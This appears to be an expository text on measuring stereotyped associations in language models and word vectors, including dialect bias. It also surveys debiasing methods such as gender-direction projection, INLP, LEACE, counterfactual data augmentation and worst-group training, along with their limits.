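In *A Two-Stage Statistical Framework for Evaluating Associative Interference in Large Language Models*, Cohen and Kincaid (2026) counted mistakes, which avoids the problem of interpreting tokens. They showed each model a word such as "salary" and two options, such as "male and career" or "female and family". The right answer was the option that contained the word's category. In half of the trials, the options went against the stereotype, so "salary" belonged with "female and career". They first checked how often each model gave a valid answer, then compared accuracy among the valid answers only, so that refusals did not count as mistakes.

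When the options went against the stereotype, Claude Sonnet 4 was 8.6 percentage points less accurate for career and family and 2.0 points less accurate for science and arts. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the gaps were 1.7 and 0.2 points. GPT-5's gaps were less than half a point and could easily be due to chance. All three models gave valid answers more than 98% of the time.

Each condition had only 80 trials, so Claude's larger gap amounts to about seven extra mistakes, and the plausible range for that gap is about 3 to 17 percentage points. Even so, the results are good evidence that this kind of interference is avoidable in language models.

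Accurate sorting is limited evidence that a model has no stereotypes. Sorting "salary" under "career" is so easy that a capable model may make no mistakes whatever associations it has. Pairing tasks without a right answer have produced different results in closely related models. In the Straattaal study, GPT-5 mini scored 0.55 on the word test and GPT-5.1 scored 0.80. The sorting and pairing tasks also tested different stereotypes, so their results don't directly conflict. But a model can evidently follow a rule well and still fall back on group associations when no rule applies.

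### Dialect as a clue to the writer

People reveal things about themselves in how they write as well as what they write about. In African American English, "he be working" means that he usually works, and a reader who knows the dialect may guess the writer's race from the grammar. Dialect can act as a proxy for race in a model, as a postcode can.

Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, studied stereotyped associations using pairs of texts with the same meaning, one in African American English and the other in Standard American English. They asked models to describe the person who had written each text, and the models chose more negative adjectives for the speakers of African American English. The researchers call this covert racism, whereas most earlier research had examined overt racism. The exact results are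 dated because the models are from 2024 or earlier, but later studies have found similar associations with other dialects.

Oldenhof and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Bui and colleagues that used the word test on German. The models linked dialect speakers with traits such as being uneducated or careless, and these associations also affected simulated hiring decisions. The bias was stronger when the prompt named the dialect than when it only included a sample of the dialect. With race in Llama 3, by contrast, making the subject clear reduced the bias. Perhaps alignment has reduced explicit bias about race but not about regional speech.

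The Straattaal study tested seven models on 75 Straattaal words and their standard equivalents, with reasoning set to a minimum. Claude Sonnet 4.5 linked Straattaal with migrant names most strongly, scoring 0.87, followed by GPT-5.1. Qwen3-30B scored close to zero, at 0.05. The study found the same effect of naming, with scores rising by 0.36 on average when the prompt stated which words were Straattaal and which names suggested a migration background.

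Most of the models also expressed these associations openly. When the researchers asked them to rate the two ways of speaking on a scale from 0 to 100, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 linked Straattaal with a migration background about 50 points more strongly than standard Dutch. Dutch participants gave a difference of 45 points. Six of the seven models placed Straattaal at least 40 points closer to "low social class" than standard Dutch. Models with higher scores on the word test tended to give more stereotyped ratings (a correlation of 0.58), whereas people's IAT scores and ratings were barely related (0.19). The clear contrast between hidden and openly expressed bias found for GPT-4 and race is largely absent here.

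Some of this knowledge is accurate. Straattaal did develop among young people from migrant families, and a model can usefully explain where "doekoe" comes from. The model would be stereotyping if it guessed from that one word where a writer's parents were born or how educated the writer is.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1, both from late 2025, are the newest models in these tests of word pairing, reasoning and dialect, so the results may not hold for models released in 2026. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a later model, greatly exaggerated the differences between social groups in survey experiments by Chen, Zhu and Zheng. Although those experiments used a different task, their results are a reason to doubt that newer models have solved the problem.

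Every message a user types to a chatbot contains clues about their dialect. Oldenhof and colleagues cite studies from 2024 and 2025 in which models performed worse, and sometimes produced more stereotyped content, when people wrote to them in non-standard dialects. This can happen without the model explicitly inferring anything about the user, because the wording of a question directly affects the wording of the answer.

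The training data may add to the problem. Developers use automatic filters to remove low-quality text before training, and a 2022 study cited by Oldenhof and colleagues found that these filters disproportionately reject writing in non-standard varieties. The remaining data contains less text by speakers of these varieties, so more of what a model learns about them may come from other people's writing.

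## Attempts to remove learned stereotypes

Engineers can try to remove a learned stereotype by editing a trained model's vectors, changing the text it learns from, changing the training objective, or requiring its predictions to pass a causal test. Editing the vectors takes the least computation because it doesn't require retraining the model.

### Projecting out the gender direction

Bolukbasi and colleagues removed gender from a word's vector by subtracting the part that lies along the gender direction. If w is the vector and g is the gender direction, scaled to length 1, then:

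new vector = w − (w · g) g

Suppose each word vector has only two numbers, the first of which is its position along the gender direction, and "nurse" is (0.6, 0.8). The inner product w · g is 0.6, so the formula subtracts (0.6, 0) and leaves (0, 0.8). The method then rescales the vector to length 1, which gives (0, 1), so the position of "nurse" along the gender direction is now 0.

A further step, equalising, adjusts pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" so that they differ only in gender. "Babysit", which had been much closer to "grandmother", is then equally close to both. Words that are gendered by definition have to keep their gender, so the researchers had to list them. They chose 218 using dictionary definitions, then trained a classifier that extended the list to 6,449 of the three million words.

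After these changes, crowd workers judged 6% of the top 150 automatically generated analogies to be stereotyped, down from 19%. Scores on standard tests of word similarity and analogies barely changed. The completion of "he is to doctor as she is to …" went from "nurse" to "physician", although the software could not have returned "doctor" in either case.

Ethayarajh and colleagues proved that projection is equivalent to training on balanced text if the vectors reproduce the co-occurrence table perfectly and analogies hold exactly. Text is balanced for a pair such as man–woman if every other word has the same co-occurrence score with both. Projection makes a word's new vector perpendicular to the difference between the vectors for "man" and "woman", so it has equal inner products with both. Under the two conditions, context vectors are a fixed multiple of word vectors, so the new vector also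 has equal inner products with the context vectors for "man" and "woman". These inner products are the word's co-occurrence scores with "man" and "woman", so the scores are equal.

Real word vectors have too few dimensions to reproduce the table perfectly. The theorem also holds only if engineers remove every difference between the words in each chosen pair, including differences the pairs don't share, and don't rescale the vectors first. Bolukbasi and colleagues rescaled the vectors and then removed only the main shared direction. Even when all the conditions hold, the guarantee covers only the chosen pairs, so a word that is neutral between "man" and "woman" may still be more strongly associated with "policeman" than with "policewoman".

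### What the neighbours still reveal

Projection moves "nurse" away from "she", but it moves "receptionist" and "caregiver" similarly, so the three words stay close together. Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, tested whether these groupings still reveal a word's gender association. They examined the projected vectors and a version of GloVe whose training concentrates gender information in a single number in each vector, which users can drop.

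They took the 500 most male and 500 most female words in the original vectors, excluding words gendered by definition, and used a program to sort them into two clusters without gender labels. They also trained a classifier on 1,000 strongly gendered words and tested it on 4,000 others. Finally, they counted how many of each profession's 100 nearest neighbours had leaned male in the original vectors.

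| Test | Original word2vec | After projection | Ordinary GloVe | Gender-neutral GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters that match gender | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Classifier accuracy on new words | 98.3% | 88.9% | 98.7% | 96.5% |
| Professions: correlation of original bias with male neighbours | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.82 | 0.79 |

The cluster result somewhat overstates the problem. The words most associated with women included "bra", "breastfeeding" and "mums", which would group together by subject even in a society without stereotypes. The professions are better evidence, since the definitions of "nurse" and "captain" don't involve gender. Software that screens résumés could still learn to prefer one cluster of words over the other without using "he" or "she".

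Removing more directions doesn't solve this. *What Does Debiasing Really Remove?* (Kresin, Dieffi and Caspi, 2026) analysed the differences between gendered word pairs in three kinds of word vectors. The strongest direction accounted for about 48% of the variation, and the top ten for over 93%. Removing the strongest direction brought neutral words' average position along the gender direction almost to zero, which is almost guaranteed when the measure and the removal use nearly the same direction. WEAT scores fell more slowly and sometimes rose again as the researchers removed more directions. Each removal also moved words further from their original positions and changed more of their neighbours.

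### Hiding a group from linear models

Engineers can let a classifier find the directions that reveal gender instead of choosing gendered word pairs by hand. In *Null It Out* (2020), Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues trained a linear classifier to separate male-leaning from female-leaning words. They projected out the direction it used, trained another classifier on what remained, and repeated this 35 times. A linear classifier's accuracy at separating the two groups fell from 100% to 49.3%, no better than guessing. After ten rounds it was 54.4%, compared with 80.7% when the researchers removed ten hand-picked directions.

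But a small neural network could still recover gender from the final vectors 85.0% of the time. Professions also still tended to have neighbours that matched their original gender bias, although the correlation fell from 0.85 to 0.73.

*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) found that one well-chosen projection blocked linear classifiers about as well as many rounds of projection, and disturbed the other words less. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) then proved that making the average vectors for women and men equal is both necessary and sufficient to stop a linear model from doing better than one that gives everybody the same answer, for the error measures commonly used in training. A linear model multiplies each number in a vector by a weight and adds up the results, so its average score for women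 is the score of the women's average vector. If women and men have the same average vector, they therefore have the same average score, whatever the weights. The paper's method, also called LEACE, makes the smallest change to the vectors that equalises the averages.

The researchers tested the method on short biographies, using a classifier that predicted each person's profession from BERT vectors. With the edited vectors, accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%, and the typical gap between how often the classifier recognised women's and men's professions fell from 0.198 to 0.084. But when the researchers refitted the classifier to the edited vectors, accuracy rose to 78.1% and the gap rose to 0.158. Hiding gender from linear models therefore doesn't ensure that a linear model will treat women and men alike. One possible reason is that women and men can have the same average vector overall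 while female and male nurses still have different averages.

Models more flexible than linear ones can detect gender even when the averages for men and women are equal. Suppose one number in the vectors is 0 for every man, −1 for half the women and 1 for the rest. Both averages are 0, so a linear model trained in the usual way learns nothing, but the rule "anyone far from zero is a woman" identifies everyone's gender correctly. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) applied LEACE to representations of celebrity faces from four image models, covering 85 pairs of attributes. On new pictures, linear models could then barely detect the erased attribute, with an average AUC of 0.54 to 0.55, but small neural networks still detected it with an AUC of 0.86 to 0.90.

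*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) aimed to stop nonlinear models too from recovering attributes such as gender. It trains one network to compress a representation and another to rebuild the original from the compressed version plus the person's gender. Because the second network receives gender separately, the compressed version doesn't need to contain it, and training penalises any statistical dependence between the compressed version and gender. On the BERT biographies, classifiers could then identify gender only about 56% of the time, roughly chance, and profession about 74% of the time. At similar levels of erasure, profession accuracy was 56% and 61% for two versions of the previous best method.

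This method's guarantee assumes that everything else in the representation is independent of gender. Biographies don't fit that assumption because some professions employ mostly women, so a person's profession reveals something about their gender. Simai and colleagues acknowledge that it is then impossible to erase gender completely and preserve everything else perfectly, although their simulations suggest that small departures from independence do little damage. Belrose and colleagues suspect that nobody can stop every nonlinear model from recovering the erased attribute without destroying other information, unless they know in detail how the data arose.

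A simpler approach is to add a sentence to the model's input without changing the model. Uriot (2024), in *On Debiasing Text Embeddings Through Context Injection*, added statements such as "This person's gender is unknown" to descriptions of people's jobs and tested 19 models that turn text into vectors. The vectors readily reflected statements such as "This person is a woman" but generally failed to represent neutrality. More capable models had stronger biases, though they also responded more to the added context.

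### Rewriting the training text

Counterfactual data augmentation changes the text before the model learns from it. A program copies each sentence that contains a gendered word and, in the copy, swaps that word for its counterpart from a list of pairs. For example, it copies "the man who pioneered the church" as "the woman who pioneered the church". If "nurse" appears near "she" 30 times and near "he" 20 times, it appears near each of them 50 times in the combined text. This balances the counts only for pairs on the list.

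Webster, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring and Reducing Gendered Correlations in Pre-trained Models*, trained BERT Large from scratch on English text that paired sentences with copies in which the gendered words were swapped. They compared this model with the ordinary one and with one given extra training with more dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training so that it relies less on any single association.

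| Measure (0 means no gender link) | Ordinary | Swapped text | More dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linking "she" to a job: correlation with women's share of the job | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Rating "a woman" and "a nurse" as similar: same correlation | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.43 |
| Biographies: how steeply the accuracy gap follows women's share | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Gendered sentence completions after nouns such as "the poetess" | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
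| Gendered sentence completions after first names | 3.4 | 3.1 | 0.7 |

Swapping words worked best on tests that used those same words. It hardly changed what the model wrote after names such as Maria, and it didn't help with real biographies, though the researchers warn that some of these are mislabelled. Swapping barely reduced accuracy, whereas the extra dropout lowered the score for identifying what pronouns refer to, from 0.93 to 0.88.

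The researchers then swapped first names beginning with A to M, choosing each replacement's gender at random. The number of gendered completions fell from 3.9 to 1.2 for those names, and from 2.5 to 2.0 for names beginning with N to Z, which they hadn't swapped. The method can therefore also affect words that aren't on the list, but much less. Training only on the swapped copies sometimes reversed the associations.

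Further training on a specific task brought back some of the gender associations, though less strongly than in the ordinary model. Swapping genders in the text can also introduce historical errors, such as giving a church founded by a man a female founder. BERT Large is very small by current standards. Developers of today's chatbots also try to discourage stereotypes after the model has learned from text, but alignment and step-by-step reasoning have had uneven results.

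### Changing what training rewards

Ordinary training minimises the average error, so it can sacrifice a small group. Suppose 95% of pictures belong to one group and 5% to another. One model gets 2% of the large group and 60% of the small group wrong, for an average error of 4.9%. Another gets 6% and 10% wrong, for an average of 6.2%. Ordinary training prefers the first model. Worst-group training prefers the second, because it minimises the highest error of any group:

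choose the model with the smallest value of max(error in group 1, error in group 2, …)

The training procedure gives more weight to whichever group currently has the highest error. This method more than doubled the worst group's accuracy on hair colour in experiments by Sagawa and colleagues. It needs some protection against memorising, such as stopping training early, because once a network fits every training picture, no group has a high error left for the weighting to correct.

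Worst-group training doesn't remove information from the model, so the model may still encode a person's gender. It also measures error against the recorded labels, so it can't correct prejudice in those labels.

A bigger practical problem is that someone has to label the group of every training example, which is expensive, and impossible for shortcuts nobody has noticed. Ghaznavi and colleagues use an ordinary model's errors instead of group labels. For each class, they select equal numbers of the held-out examples with the highest and lowest errors, then retrain only the model's last layer on them. High-error examples tend to be exceptions to the shortcut, so the selection is more balanced than the original data.

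The researchers chose the method's settings without group labels by splitting more held-out data into artificial "environments" where the shortcut is more or less common. On datasets with spurious correlations, the share of exceptions to the shortcut differed by an average of 28.7 percentage points between these environments. The researchers report near-optimal accuracy for the worst group. They also built pictures with two misleading features, only one of which had labels, and found that methods using fewer group labels worked better on both. A method given labels for one shortcut can fix that one and leave the model relying on the other.

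Invariant prediction uses environments more directly, by searching for relations that stay the same across them. In the hypothetical job records where training explains the gap, group B's success rate is higher in regions where a larger share of its members have had training, but the relation between training and success is the same in every region. A model restricted to stable relations would use training and ignore the group.

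This works only if the records include training and the regions differ. If customers avoid members of B everywhere, the link between group and low success is also stable, so the method has no basis for discarding it. Invariant prediction is therefore better suited to removing correlations that hold only in some settings, such as the one between cows and grass in photographs, than to removing a prejudice found throughout a society.

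### Counterfactual fairness

Matt Kusner and colleagues proposed counterfactual fairness in 2017 as a test for individual predictions. A prediction passes if the same person would have received it had they belonged to another group. Writing U for the facts about the person that group membership doesn't affect, the condition is:

prediction(U, group set to A) = prediction(U, group set to B)

Suppose members of group A receive tutoring that adds 10 points to an exam score, and members of group B don't. An applicant from B scores 60. To apply the test, an auditor infers the applicant's untutored level (60), changes the group to A, and works out the new score (70). A university that ranks applicants by raw score fails the test, because the same person would have ranked higher in group A. A university that subtracts 10 points from the score of every member of A passes, because the applicant gets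 60 either way. The university couldn't make this correction if group membership were deleted from the data, because it needs to know who belongs to which group.

The answer depends on the causal diagram. Suppose instead that the groups are religions and that membership has no effect on tutoring, but children in cities are more likely both to belong to A and to have a tutor. The records of group and score could be identical to those in the previous case. Changing the applicant's religion would now leave the score at 60, so the raw score passes the test. The corrected score fails because it would give the same applicant 50 as a member of A. The auditor can't tell which diagram is right from more records of the same kind, and needs assumptions or other evidence.

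It is also unclear what changing someone's race or sex would mean. An auditor can change the name on a résumé and send both versions to employers, as Bertrand and Mullainathan did, but this tests only how employers react to a name. Changing a person's race from birth might also change their neighbourhood, their school and how teachers treated them. Some people think these experiences are part of what race is, in which case nobody can change race while holding them fixed. Others think the question makes sense if the auditor specifies which consequences to change. That choice is partly moral, because someone who thinks an applicant should keep their actual qualifications in the comparison will get a different answer from someone who thinks the qualifications themselves reflect discrimination.

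### When removal takes useful information with it

Removing group information lowers accuracy more when the group and the label are closely linked. Ravfogel and colleagues showed this with a model that sorted tweets in African American English and Standard American English into happy and sad. When each dialect made up half of each category, removing dialect information by projection lowered accuracy only from 76% to 75%. When 80% of the happy tweets and 20% of the sad ones were in African American English, accuracy fell from 84% to 67%, although the gap between the dialects also shrank, from 0.45 to 0.15.

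Medicine has many such links, since age and sex are related to many diseases. He and colleagues measured the harm from erasing a linked attribute, using 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the attribute to erase was the presence of a chest tube, which doctors use to treat the condition. Although a chest tube is a sign of treatment rather than a social group, the same calculation would apply to sex or age.

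About 88% of the patients' X-rays with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without a tube. If a perfect model scored X-rays 1 for a collapsed lung and 0 otherwise, its scores would average 0.88 with a tube and 0.11 without. LEACE requires these averages to be equal. Subtracting 0.77 from the score of every X-ray with a tube could achieve this, but a collapsed lung with a tube would then score 0.23, much closer to a healthy lung without a tube (0) than to a collapsed lung without a tube (1).

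Real scores are noisier, and LEACE greatly reduced a linear model's ability to detect a collapsed lung, with its AUC falling from 0.907 to 0.731. Part of that loss may be welcome, because a model that relies on tubes mostly finds patients whom doctors have already treated. But the AUC also fell from 0.886 to 0.808 among X-rays without tubes, so LEACE removed signs of disease as well. A small neural network's AUC fell only from 0.918 to 0.897. Models given the diagnosis could still detect the tube among X-rays with the same diagnosis, with an AUC of 0.771.

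He and colleagues proved that the conflict is unavoidable when the task and the attribute are linked. Any edit that hides the attribute from linear models both overall and among people with the same diagnosis also removes all the information those models could use to predict the diagnosis. Their alternative hides the attribute only among people with the same diagnosis. This restored the linear model's AUC to 0.865 and left the tube about as detectable as before, at 0.767. Applied to biographies, the same method would keep the link between nursing and women but try to hide whether a particular nurse is a woman.

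Even a perfect edit would leave the causes of a group difference in place. In the job records, erasing group membership when nothing else is recorded gives all 600 people the same predicted 50% chance of success, but most members of group B still haven't had the training. Projection, swapped sentences and worst-group training don't directly change who has had it either, though they could do so indirectly if employers acted on the new predictions. In Coate and Loury's model, for example, an employer who started to judge both groups alike might give members of B a reason to train.
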